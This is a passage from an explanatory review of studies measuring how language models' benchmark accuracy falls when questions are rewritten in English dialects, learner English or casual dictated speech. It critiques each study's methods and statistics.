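| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | −9 | −18 | −1 | −113 | −141 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | −3 | −16 | −9 | −24 | −52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | −23 | −26 | +38 | −67 | −78 |
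| Phi-3-Small | 53.0 | 42.1 | −114 | −2 | −18 | +1 | −133 |
| Mixtral | 38.8 | 27.4 | −16 | −63 | −54 | −6 | −139 |

The changes by task come from the detailed results for each of the seven tests. The main table in the later version of the paper seems to have its "Logic" and "Math" labels swapped. Its "Logic" score for GPT-4o is 0.933, the same as the model's score on both mathematics tests, and the totals work out only if the "Logic" column covers 300 items, the size of the mathematics set.

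Most of GPT-4o's overall gap of 11.6 points comes from planning, where its score fell from 78.3% in standard English to 31.2% in dialect. It answered 141 fewer items correctly in dialect, and planning accounted for 113 of them. On the other 976 items, it answered 28 fewer correctly, a gap of 2.9 points. Asking it to think step by step raised its planning score in dialect to 66.2%, compared with 76.2% in standard English, but it still answered 28 fewer of the other items correctly in dialect.

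OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before every answer, lost only four planning items. Its total loss of 32 items is still very probably real, because it would be statistically insignificant only if o1 had correctly answered in dialect at least 118 of the 131 items it got wrong in standard English. LogicBench accounts for 19 of the 32 items. As with the Vietnamese inference items, the rewriting may have changed which answer is correct for some items.

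Step-by-step prompting helped other models much less. Claude Sonnet lost 67 items without it and 70 with it. Across the 11 models in the first version of the paper, the average gap was 7.3 points without it and 7.0 with it.

### Instructions in dialect

The writers rewrote the instructions as well as the problems. In the standard mathematics items, the model has to simplify its answer and put it between two tags so a program can find it. One dialect version of these instructions begins "Bet, so here's whatsup" and tells the model to "wrap it up inside" the tags. A model that solves the problem but misinterprets these instructions will probably get no credit.

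Several of the losses look like this kind of failure. Mixtral's score on the 200 LogicBench questions fell from 48.5% to 11.0% (22 correct answers). Half of the questions are yes-or-no, and guessing on those 100 would give about 50 correct answers. Mixtral must often have failed to give an answer the program could recognise.

Phi-3-Small lost 114 code items but only two logic items. Every function in the code items has to be called *python_function*, because the automatic checks look for that name. In one dialect item, the naming instruction is missing a word: "make sure the function name right, which gotta python_function". A correct function with any other name would fail the checks. Nobody has reported how often that happened, but if the model were generally weak at reasoning in dialect, it would probably have lost more than two logic items.

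The instructions may also affect how much of its working a model writes out. Llama-3.1-70B got 68.0% of the GSM8K problems right in standard English and 92.0% in dialect, the reverse of what one would expect. When told to think step by step, it scored 86.7% in standard English, but its dialect score rose only to 92.7%. The most likely explanation is that the standard instructions led it to answer immediately, while the dialect instructions led it to show its working first.

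Something similar may explain GPT-4o's planning scores, with the two varieties reversed. With step-by-step prompting, it got 84 more planning items right in dialect and five fewer in standard English. It may already have been writing out its working for the standard items. If so, much of the 113-item loss reflects how the prompt's style affected the length of the answers, and GPT-4o may have understood the dialect fairly well. Comparing the lengths of its answers would test this. A better design would pair standard instructions with dialect problems and dialect instructions with standard problems.

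### Typos with the same perplexity

Lin and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why dialect lowers the scores. The first was about perplexity, which was roughly twice as high for the dialect items:

| | Standard | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.4 | 17.5 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 7.1 | 15.9 |

High perplexity cannot fully explain the drop on dialect items for Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium. The researchers added typos to the standard items, replacing, deleting and inserting characters at rates of up to 6%, until the perplexity was higher than that of the dialect items. Both models still did better on these items than on the dialect items. Phi-3-Mini, the smallest of the three models, did worse on the items with typos.

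Lin and colleagues infer that adding more AAVE to the training data may not close the gap, but their experiment does not establish this. Because perplexity is an average, two texts can reach the same value in different ways. A typo makes a few tokens very unexpected, but the rest of the sentence usually shows what the word should be. "Cop a fishing pole" contains only familiar words, but a model has to know that "cop" means "buy", which more training on AAVE could well teach it. The typo versions also kept the standard instructions, with typos added, so the rewritten instructions could account for part of the difference.

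Phi-3-Mini's result is apparently not typical of small models. *The Dialect Tax* repeats the comparison on nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Deleting 15% of the characters roughly doubled the perplexity of a typical item, while the dialect version raised it by about 65%. Yet the dialect version lowered accuracy by 3.09 points on average, and none of the random character changes or machine translations lowered it by more than 1.23.

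### Dialect grammar inserted by rule

In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues used a program to insert features of AAVE into the standard items, following the grammatical rules of Multi-VALUE. They did this at four densities, from a quarter of the possible changes to all of them, and tested three GPT models and two Phi-3 models. Scores generally fell further as the density rose, so the grammar alone lowers them somewhat. But even at full density, the drop was usually far smaller than with the human rewrites. Phi-3-Mini was again the exception, and lost more on the program's items than on the human rewrites.

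The features that the rules cover are therefore not enough to explain most models' losses. People changed many other things when they rewrote the items. The standard version of one code item has a one-sentence description of the task and two examples with their outputs. The writer made additions that no rule about verb forms would produce, putting "Aight, Listen" and "feel me?" in the description and explaining each output in its own sentence, such as "That's gon' give you False cuz ain't none of 'em numbers close enough". *Endive*, which covers five English dialects, uses a language model for the rewriting, guided by examples that native speakers have verified.

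Lin and colleagues conclude that tests made by rule-based conversion understate how badly models handle real dialect. They may be right, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the original problems are public, and models have probably seen many of them in training. Rules leave most of the words in place, so a model may still recognise the problem, whereas a free rewrite in any variety of English makes that harder. ReDial, like VialectBench, has no free rewrites in standard English to measure this effect. Second, people asked to write in dialect may use more of it than they would when typing a question to a chatbot.

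### Rephrasing in standard English first

If dialect wording is the obstacle, a model might do better if it translates the question first. In the third experiment, Lin and colleagues added one sentence to every prompt: "Let's rephrase the query in Standard English first, then answer the question."

Scores generally rose, but they also rose on the standard items, which needed no rephrasing, so some of the benefit must come from writing something out before answering. Even with the extra sentence in the prompt, the models did worse on the dialect items than on the standard items without it. The gap would be larger if both prompts included the sentence, which is the fairer comparison. The answers also tended to be longer, especially for GPT-4o and GPT-4. Companies charge for these models by the token, so a dialect speaker who used this remedy would pay more and still get worse answers than a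 standard speaker.

So asking for a rephrasing is not an adequate fix, at least for these models, and the reason is unclear. A perfect rephrasing would reproduce the standard item, so the remaining gap could come from mistakes in the rephrasing or from the dialect text, which is still in the prompt when the model answers. Giving the model only the rephrased question, in a new session, would distinguish between the two.

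There were certainly mistakes in the rephrasing. One dialect problem asks how many years James and his cousin "have got between them", meaning the difference in their ages. GPT-4o turned this into "How old is his cousin now?" (The dialect phrase is not ideal either, since years "between them" can also mean the sum of two ages.)

Other errors look more like lapses in reasoning. In one problem, the task is to work out how many more movies than books there are in a series with 8 books and 10 movies. The problem also includes the numbers of books someone read (19) and movies they watched (61). GPT-4o ignored those numbers in the standard version but used them after rephrasing the dialect one. In another case it set up a formula and never finished the calculation. Lin and colleagues chose these examples from the mathematics items and do not say how common each kind of error was. GPT-4o lost only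 one mathematics item overall when it answered without rephrasing, so there were few dialect errors to choose from.

### GPT-5.5 and other newer models

*The Dialect Tax* also contains the main replication, from August 2026, on a corrected set of 1,200 items. It covers eight models, each tested with step-by-step reasoning and with an instruction not to reason. The scores are averages of the four tasks:

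| Model | Standard, step by step (%) | AAVE, step by step (%) | Gap (points) | Gap without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3, larger model | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
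| Gemma 3, 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Every model did worse in dialect, both with reasoning (by 3.5 points on average) and without it (by 3.3). In these tests the larger model had the smaller gap in three of the four families, although the differences are often slight. Lin and colleagues had found that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

GPT-5.5's gap is much smaller than GPT-4o's was, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. With step-by-step reasoning, the model got 37 fewer of the 1,200 items right in dialect, a difference that is statistically significant at the usual threshold however many individual answers flipped. Its planning score fell only slightly, by 8 of 225 items, and it also got 13 fewer items right in logic, 10 in code and 6 in mathematics. Misread instructions would be more likely to cause a large drop in one task than small drops in all four, so the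 gap seems more likely to come from the dialect problems themselves or from small flaws in the rewriting.

The replication also partly tests the effect of the instructions. For the code items, it removed the instructions from the text and had a program add them back when the test ran, which probably gave both versions of each item the same instructions. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-70B. With step-by-step prompting, it lost 22 of the 314 original code items in dialect, but none of the 313 corrected ones. The instructions may have caused all 22 losses, although the corrected items differ from the originals in other ways too. The instructions can't be the only cause of code errors in general, since Llama lost 10 of the corrected items when told not to reason, and GPT-5.5 lost 10 when it did reason.

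Another possible cause of the gap is the way models split words into tokens. For example, "building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" becomes three. *The Dialect Tax* tested this on ReDial by having nine small models process every text, in both varieties, one character at a time. The gap should have shrunk if token splitting caused it, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

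## English dialects produced by grammatical rules

ReDial has 1,216 pairs in one dialect. Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program that Lin and colleagues used for comparison, covers 50 English dialects. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used Multi-VALUE to rewrite more than 30,000 questions.

### How the rules rewrite a sentence

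Ziems and colleagues took the features for Multi-VALUE from eWAVE, a database in which linguists recorded how common each of 235 grammatical features is in each variety of English. Multi-VALUE labels the parts of speech in a sentence and identifies which words depend on which, then applies a rule only where the sentence has the structure that rule requires. For example, Singapore English has a passive with "give". The rule for it applies to a passive verb with a "by" phrase, and would turn "The boy was scolded by his teacher" into "The boy give his teacher scold".

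This is an invented question after three rules, worked through by hand:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Do you think there is life on Mars if Mars is a desert? |
| *Y'all* for "you" | Do y'all think there is life on Mars if Mars is a desert? |
| No "is" before a noun phrase | Do y'all think there is life on Mars if Mars a desert? |
| *It* for "there" | Do y'all think it is life on Mars if Mars a desert? |

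By default, Multi-VALUE applies a feature wherever it can if eWAVE lists it as pervasive or obligatory in the dialect, as it does for these three in AAVE. It applies less common features 60% of the time and rare ones 30%.

Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers of ten dialects mark any changes made by the rules that sounded ungrammatical. Of the 92 rules with enough examples, 55 were always right and none was right less than 81% of the time. But errors add up when several rules change the same sentence, so five rules that are each right 95% of the time would produce a fully correct sentence only 77% of the time. In a set of reading questions, the speakers accepted 82.7% of the rewrites in Chicano English, which differs little from the standard, and 66.1% of those in Indian English, which has many more features.

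The program also fails on some sentences. Pan and colleagues had to leave out 17% of the questions in one of their tests, and *Endive* reports that the success rate varies between datasets and dialects.

### Feature density

Feature density measures how strongly dialectal a text is. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) calculates it by dividing the number of dialect features by the number of words or other tokens. The last version of the Mars question has three features in 12 words, a density of 0.25. Studies that use Multi-VALUE also use "density" for the share of possible changes that the program makes. In that sense, a density of 1.0 means that the program makes every possible change.

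Few speakers would produce text that uses every dialect feature wherever it can occur. Someone who uses each of three features half the time, independently of the others, will use all three in one in eight sentences that allow them. With ten features, the figure is about one in a thousand. In practice the choices are linked, because a person relaxed enough to drop "is" will probably say "y'all" too. But most people still vary which features they use between sentences.

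Ziems and colleagues had speakers of Indian English correct the program's questions to estimate the effect of its errors. RoBERTa, a small older model, lost 5.7 points on the uncorrected questions and 4.1 on the corrected ones. BERT lost 6.4 and 4.9. Testing on the uncorrected questions therefore overstated the loss by about a third.

On ReDial, by contrast, human rewrites usually reduced models' performance more than rewrites produced by rules. The speakers who helped Ziems and colleagues only edited the program's output, while ReDial's writers rewrote the items freely. Applying every rule therefore shows the worst case for a dialect's grammar, but not for the dialect as a whole.

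### Losses on questions answered correctly in standard English

Pan and colleagues tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on three question sets, none of which specifically tests common sense. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ has science exam questions, and MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects. The program rewrote the questions in six varieties of English and did not change the answers or any accompanying text.

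Singapore English usually caused the largest losses. The last column gives the share of the questions answered correctly in standard English that the model then got wrong in dialect:

| | Standard (%) | Singapore English (%) | Gap (points) | Correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BoolQ** | | | | |
| Gemma-2B | 71.3 | 66.5 | 4.8 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.4 | 79.8 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.7 | 84.6 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
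| **SciQ** | | | | |
| Gemma-2B | 94.3 | 91.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.6 | 94.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.7 | 96.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| **MMLU** | | | | |
| Gemma-2B | 34.1 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 58.5 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5 | 68.7 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

The paper's headline result, a drop of up to 20%, comes from figures like those in the last column. The largest accuracy gap on the full set of questions is 5.6 points.

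The two measures differ because the last column leaves out beneficial flips. If a is the number of questions a model gets right in both forms and b is the number of harmful flips, then

share of correct answers lost = b / (a + b)

The score in standard English is 100% by construction, so the dialect score can only be equal or lower. This can be misleading. On MMLU, Gemma-2B answered 3,974 questions correctly in standard English and got about 850 of them wrong in dialect. But its overall accuracy stayed the same, so it must have answered about 850 others correctly only in dialect.

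Pan and colleagues chose this measure to focus on questions that a model can answer. But a correct answer can also be a lucky guess. MMLU questions have four options, and Gemma-2B's 34.1% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guessed at random every time would lose 75% of its correct answers and have no accuracy gap. The measure also counts random changes from right to wrong answers as effects of dialect.

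Most of the gaps are still real, but they are much smaller than 20%. In AAVE, they range from −0.1 to 3.5 points. GPT-4o-mini had about 930 harmful flips on MMLU and 610 beneficial ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

In the paper's main table, GPT-4o-mini loses 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, one of the larger unconditioned figures. That figure compares the model's score on all the standard questions with its score on only those that the program changed, which were harder to begin with. On the same 6,772 questions, the model scored about 66.5% in standard English and 65.4% in Chicano English, a gap of 1.1 points.

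In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used an online tool to convert 100 factual questions into AAVE and found no significant loss of accuracy in any of three models. Error rates rose by three percentage points in two models and fell by one in the third. A sample of 100 questions is too small to rule out losses like those above.

### Three rules and their share of the loss

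Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time. They singled out the three in the Mars example (*y'all*, no "is" before a noun phrase, and *it* for "there"). They report that each accounts for at least 45% of the loss, and for 64% to 85% of it in the American dialects. These shares cover only the questions that a given rule can change and that the model got right in standard English.

Over all questions, the three rules explain much less. Replacing "there" with *it* lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions it applied to, but those were only 5% of the set. *Y'all* lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on 4% of the questions, and dropping "is" lowered it by 1.0 on 18%. Together, the three rules lowered accuracy over the whole set by about 0.4 points. The average loss in AAVE, over the three models and all the questions, is about 1.4 points, so the rules account for roughly a quarter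 of it, ignoring any interaction between them.

The shares are probably higher on the filtered questions because almost any rewording will flip a model's least stable answers. Another of Pan and colleagues' experiments, on three rules of Singapore English, supports this:

| Loss in points | All questions | Right in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| No prepositions | 0.49 | 2.79 |
| No "is" before a noun phrase | 0.34 | 2.95 |
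| *One* in place of "that" or "who" | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Sum of the three | 1.21 | 8.25 |
| All three rules at once | 2.00 | 5.77 |

Across all questions, applying the three rules together caused a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses, but on the filtered questions it caused a smaller loss than that sum. An unstable answer may flip under any of the rules, so adding the separate losses can count it three times.

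Some of the individual changes are also doubtful. One BoolQ question became "can y'all drive with a beer in texas", and GPT-4o-mini's answer changed from no to yes. The "you" in the original means people in general, but "y'all" normally addresses a group. Another question became "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", which speakers of AAVE would understand but other people might not. Pan and colleagues note that human readers may struggle with some dialect grammar too, but they report no human scores.

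### Trans-EnV and the drop of 46.3 points

*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used language models to apply the rules. GPT-4 wrote a guideline for each feature, with questions to decide whether the feature fits a sentence, and steps for adding it. Gemma-2-27B followed the guidelines, and Llama-3.3-70B rejected any step that seemed to change the meaning. Together, the models converted six tests into 38 varieties of English. Eighteen are regional dialects, and the other 20 imitate learners of English with ten different first languages, at a basic and an intermediate level.

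Two of the six tests are about common sense. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. In WinoGrande, it decides which of two nouns belongs in a blank, as in this invented example: "The sofa did not fit through the door because the ___ was too narrow." These are the average losses of the seven models, in points:

| Test | Subject | Dialects | Learner English |
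|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 1.7 | 14.5 |
| ARC | School science | 0.9 | 11.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 10.9 | 39.4 |

The average loss in accuracy from dialect on HellaSwag is small partly because o4-mini scored higher in dialect (86.0%) than in standard English (79.4%). This may be due to a problem with the format of its answers to the standard English questions. The other six models lost 1.9 points on average.

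Lee and colleagues conclude that wording affects reasoning more than knowledge. For dialects, this conclusion depends entirely on the WinoGrande results, because scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fall by an average of 1.3 points, the same as on the three knowledge tests.

*Trans-EnV* gives the maximum drop as 46.3 points without identifying the result. The figure matches Gemini 2.5 Pro on WinoGrande, which scored 91.1% in standard English and an average of 44.8% in the ten basic-level learner varieties. In an earlier version of the paper, with slightly different averages, it matches Qwen2.5-72B at the intermediate level. The tables include a larger drop of 52.1 points, for Qwen2.5-72B in the intermediate English of Spanish speakers. The average losses reported for regional dialects are much smaller, with a maximum of 12.5 points and most below 3.

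A score of 44.8% is hard to interpret, because guessing between two nouns would give about 50%. Either the models often chose neither noun, since the prompt allowed "none of the above" as an answer, or the rewriting reversed some of the correct answers. For the learner varieties, Gemma-2-27B also replaced difficult words with simpler ones, and if it replaced one of the two nouns, the sentence might no longer match the options. This step was not applied to the dialect versions, and their average scores stayed above 60%.

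#### How the researchers checked the rewrites

Three graduate students with training in English grammar judged 25 rewrites from each of six models. They accepted 23 of the 25 (92%) by Gemma-2-27B. They checked whether the model had followed the guideline and kept the meaning, but not whether a speaker of the dialect would say the sentence. The average WinoGrande item has about three features, and if each feature is right 92% of the time, 78% of three-feature items will be entirely right.

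Human reviewers separately checked Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and found that about one in six of the rewrites it accepted had changed the meaning. Not every such change affects the answer, but this error rate is higher than any of the average dialect losses. The model was instructed to ignore missing prepositions, which may partly explain the errors. In one mathematics problem, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert", which no longer clearly compares the two men.

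The number of dialect features per item may explain some of the differences in scores between dialects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.3% on the Newfoundland versions of WinoGrande, which have 7.6 features per item, and 90.0% on the versions for southeastern England, which have 0.3. Lee and colleagues suggest that models have seen less text in the dialects where they do worst, but those dialects also tend to have more features per item. More features do not always mean a lower score, since Gemini did better in Bahamian English, with 6.2 features per item, than in Welsh English, with 3.0.

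### Training on dialect text

Ziems and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by training on rewritten text. RoBERTa scored 81.8% on reading questions in standard English and 68.8% on the Singapore English versions. After training on questions rewritten using the same rules, it scored 80.2% on the Singapore English versions, though it may mainly have learned those rules.

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, used real speech and writing instead, about 20 million tokens from 18 national and regional varieties. They then trained the models to follow instructions in standard English. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and VALUE is a version of it that rules have converted into AAVE:

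| | GLUE before (%) | GLUE after (%) | VALUE before (%) | VALUE after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The gap narrowed for all three models, but only Qwen became much better in dialect. Llama's gap shrank mainly because its standard score fell, and Gemma did worse on both tests. Even Qwen's improvement may not be due to the dialect text, because its VALUE score fell to 50.3% after training on that text and rose only with the training on instructions.

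### Dialect requests to email agents

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, used Multi-VALUE at a density of 1.0 to rewrite requests to email assistants. EnronQA has questions about a person's emails, and in ToolTalk and WorkBench the assistant has to carry out tasks. The table gives the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on the original requests in per cent, then the change in points:

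| | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0 | +4.1 |

The last three rows show a language model's rewrites in other styles, which provide some of the control for rewording that VialectBench and ReDial lack. On EnronQA, four kinds of plain rewrite changed accuracy by at most half a point, while every dialect lowered it by at least 2.6 points. Rewording alone therefore does not seem to explain the loss, although the plain rewrites stayed closer to the original wording. On ToolTalk, which has only 50 conversations, concise requests lowered performance about as much as Singapore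 English did, and indirect requests lowered it more than any dialect.

Most of the drop in accuracy on EnronQA came after the search for the right email. Across the four dialects, the system found that email 0.9 points less often but answered correctly 3.0 points less often. Chen and colleagues also examined wrong answers the model gave when it had the right email. When the model had answered the original request correctly, its characteristic error after a change of style or dialect was misreading the request.

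## Questions as people speak them

When people dictate their questions, as many now do, the text a model receives depends on how they talk and on the software that transcribes their speech. People speaking without preparation hesitate, start again and string clauses together. A verbatim transcript keeps all of this, but some dictation tools first use a language model to tidy it up.

In August 2026, Hu and colleagues measured the effect of both with HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), a set of 17 ways to change a written question. Eleven imitate speech or dictation and six imitate typing errors. They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4) on six benchmarks:

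- *Mathematics*: the school word problems of GSM8K, and two newer sets in the same style, GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k.
- *Code*: the Python tasks of HumanEval.
- *Multiple choice*: science questions with ten options from MMLU-Pro, and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA.

Nobody actually spoke the questions. One of the tested models, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote them as speech.

### One question in several forms

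These are four forms of a GSM8K problem. The answer is 240 if a month has four weeks.

| | Written | Casual speech | Prepared speech | Compressed dictation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | – | um, so, like | So | – |
| First fact | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week | if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper, you know, every week | Miguel uses two pads of paper each week | if he uses 2 pads |
| Second fact | If there are 30 sheets on a pad | and each pad has thirty sheets, right | If each pad has thirty sheets | of 30 sheets per week |
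| Question | how many sheets does he use every month? | then how many sheets does he use in a, uh, month? | how many sheets does he use in a month? | How many sheets does Miguel use in a month (comes first) |

The casual version imitates a podcast and the prepared version imitates a talk. Qwen2.5-7B then cleaned up the casual version in two ways, as a dictation tool might. *Tidying* had to keep the facts in the same order and the question at the end, and here it only removed the fillers. *Compressing* had to make the text as short as possible and could reorder it. The average question has 41 words in writing, 69 in casual speech and 26 after compression.

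Only the question changed, not the answer options or the format instructions, so these results avoid the problem of rewritten instructions in ReDial.

### Losses by benchmark

The first row of this table gives the models' average score on the written questions. The other rows give the loss in points, except in the last column:

| | GSM8K | GSM1k | Code | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | Relative loss, all six (%) |
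|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score (%) | 71.8 | 65.1 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 58.6 | – |
| Casual speech | 5.7 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Casual, fillers deleted | 6.2 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Casual, tidied | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Casual, compressed | 26.3 | 22.6 | 14.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 24.1 |
| Prepared speech | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Written, fillers added | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
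| Written, neighbouring keys hit | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

Hu and colleagues calculated the last column by dividing each benchmark's score on the changed questions by its score on the written ones, then taking the geometric mean of the six ratios. Scores fell by an average of 4.6 points for casual speech, 2.5 for prepared speech and 15.3 for compressed dictation.

Most of the loss on code came from one model, Qwen3-8B, which lost 20.3 points with casual speech. The other four models lost an average of about 2.7 points.

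Writing numbers as words lowered the mathematics scores by just 0.3 to 1.0 points. The loss may be this small only for simple word problems. *Towards Spoken Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports lower accuracy when problems full of symbols and formulas are spelled out as someone would read them aloud.

### Whether the rewrites ask the same question

Qwen2.5-7B also checked whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning. It accepted 94% of the prepared versions, 89% of the casual ones, 83% of the tidied ones and 73% of the compressed ones. The losses in the table include the rejected rewrites. Excluding them lowers the relative loss for compressed dictation from 24.1% to 14.9%, but leaves it almost unchanged for casual speech, at 7.0%, and prepared speech, at 3.7%.

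Even the lower figure may be too high, because a model doesn't check its own work reliably. Hu and colleagues examined by hand 20 GSM8K problems that Llama-3.1-8B had solved in their original wording but not when rewritten as casual speech. All 20 rewrites had passed the check, but three had changed the problem's meaning. Moving the question to the front of a mathematics problem, by rule and without rewording, caused a relative loss of 3.0% overall but 23.3% on the items that the check accepted. Either the second figure is a mistake or the check accepted a very unrepresentative selection.

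The result for the tidied version is better supported, because Hu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriter. The two rewriters produced identical wording for only 4.5% of the questions, but the losses were similar (7.0% and 8.1%). Qwen2.5-7B may still have had some advantage on questions it wrote itself, as Latxa may have had in Basque.

Hu and colleagues advise developers of dictation tools not to restructure what users say. The evidence for this advice is weaker than the 24.1% figure suggests, because that figure comes from a small model instructed to be as brief as possible. They tested no commercial dictation tools. They also report no human scores and did not have speakers check whether the casual versions sound natural, so it is unknown whether people would find those versions harder too.

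### Fillers and sentence structure

Two experiments tested whether fillers such as "um" cause the loss. In one, a program added only fillers to the written questions, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points on average. In the other, a program deleted the fillers from the casual versions. The loss went from 4.6 points to 4.8, a difference well within chance, which suggests that fillers are not the main problem.

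Fillers can therefore cause errors, but something else in casual speech causes as many without them. Hu and colleagues suggest that any one of several features of casual speech is enough to cause errors, so removing one doesn't help.

Both experiments produced some odd text. The inserted fillers come at regular intervals, so some fall where few speakers would hesitate, as in "how many sheets does I mean, he use". Natural fillers may cause a smaller loss. Deleting fillers left stray commas, as in "if Miguel, uses two pads of paper". These commas are unlikely to matter much, because the tidied versions have normal punctuation and lost nearly as much. Removing all capitals and punctuation from the written questions also caused a relative loss of only 2.7%.

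Sentence structure is a more likely cause. Written questions average 2.4 full stops and 2.2 commas, while casual ones average 0.8 full stops and 18.3 commas because the facts run together in one long sentence. Prepared speech has as many full stops as writing, and its loss is about half as large as that of casual speech.

One of the 20 problems that Hu and colleagues examined by hand shows how this can lead to errors. It includes the sentence "A DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks", and the task is to work out how many more times someone can play two DVDs, one already played 356 times and the other 135. From the written version, Llama correctly calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509. In the casual version, the limit was part of a long chain of clauses, and Llama applied it to the two DVDs together, giving 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

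In 11 of the 20 errors, the model attached a fact to the wrong thing or left it out. In five more, it worked out the intermediate amounts correctly but answered a different question from the one asked. One solution failed in some other way, and the last three errors were on the rewrites that had changed the problem's meaning. None of the 20 was an arithmetic error. The sample covers only one model and one benchmark, and it leaves out problems that the model solved only when they were worded casually.

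*VocalBench-DF* (2025), which tests models that take speech as input, also found that fillers matter less than other features of hesitant speech. The models kept about 90% of their accuracy on fluent speech when the speaker used filler words or paused. About half of the types of disfluency that affected the language itself brought the average below 76%.

### Surviving tokens

Hu and colleagues also looked for a single measure that would predict the damage from both speech and typing errors. They split each written question into tokens, as the tested model would, and counted how many were still there after the change. Across 18 kinds of change, the share of surviving tokens had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, so the more tokens survived, the smaller the loss. The number of new tokens predicted much less (a correlation of −0.28). These are five of the changes:

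| | Original tokens surviving (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed dictation | 52.1 | 15.3 |
| Every second function word dropped | 94.2 | 0.15 |
| Fillers added | 94.7 | 2.6 |
| Question moved to the front | 95.7 | 1.8 |
| Words swapped for others that sound alike | 99.0 | 0.33 |

Leaving out compressed dictation, an extreme case, raises the correlation to 0.82. But with only 18 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Several of the spoken forms are also versions of the same text, so there are fewer than 18 independent points.

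The middle three rows have almost the same share of surviving tokens, but only one of the three changes was harmless. The measure doesn't capture that adding fillers puts uninformative words among the relevant ones, or that moving the question changes the order in which the model reads the facts.

Typing errors are another problem for this explanation. Swapping two letters ("sehets" for "sheets") should disrupt a token about as much as replacing a letter. But when Hu and colleagues changed 15.7% of characters with each type of error, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. A model can apparently recover a word from its letters even when the original token is gone. The typo control in ReDial also suggested that unexpected tokens alone do not determine how much accuracy falls.

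The number of original tokens kept in a rewrite may be a good predictor partly because rewrites that keep few of them have usually changed the sentence structure too, and are more likely to have changed the meaning.

### Multiple choice and common sense

On mathematics and code, the six spoken forms lower scores by an average of 6 to 7 points more than the six typing errors do. Excluding compressed dictation reduces the difference to 3 to 5 points. On the two multiple-choice tests, the spoken forms and the typing errors lower scores by about the same amount. The average drops differ by 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro (standard deviation across the models 1.3) and by less than 0.1 on TruthfulQA (standard deviation 0.6).

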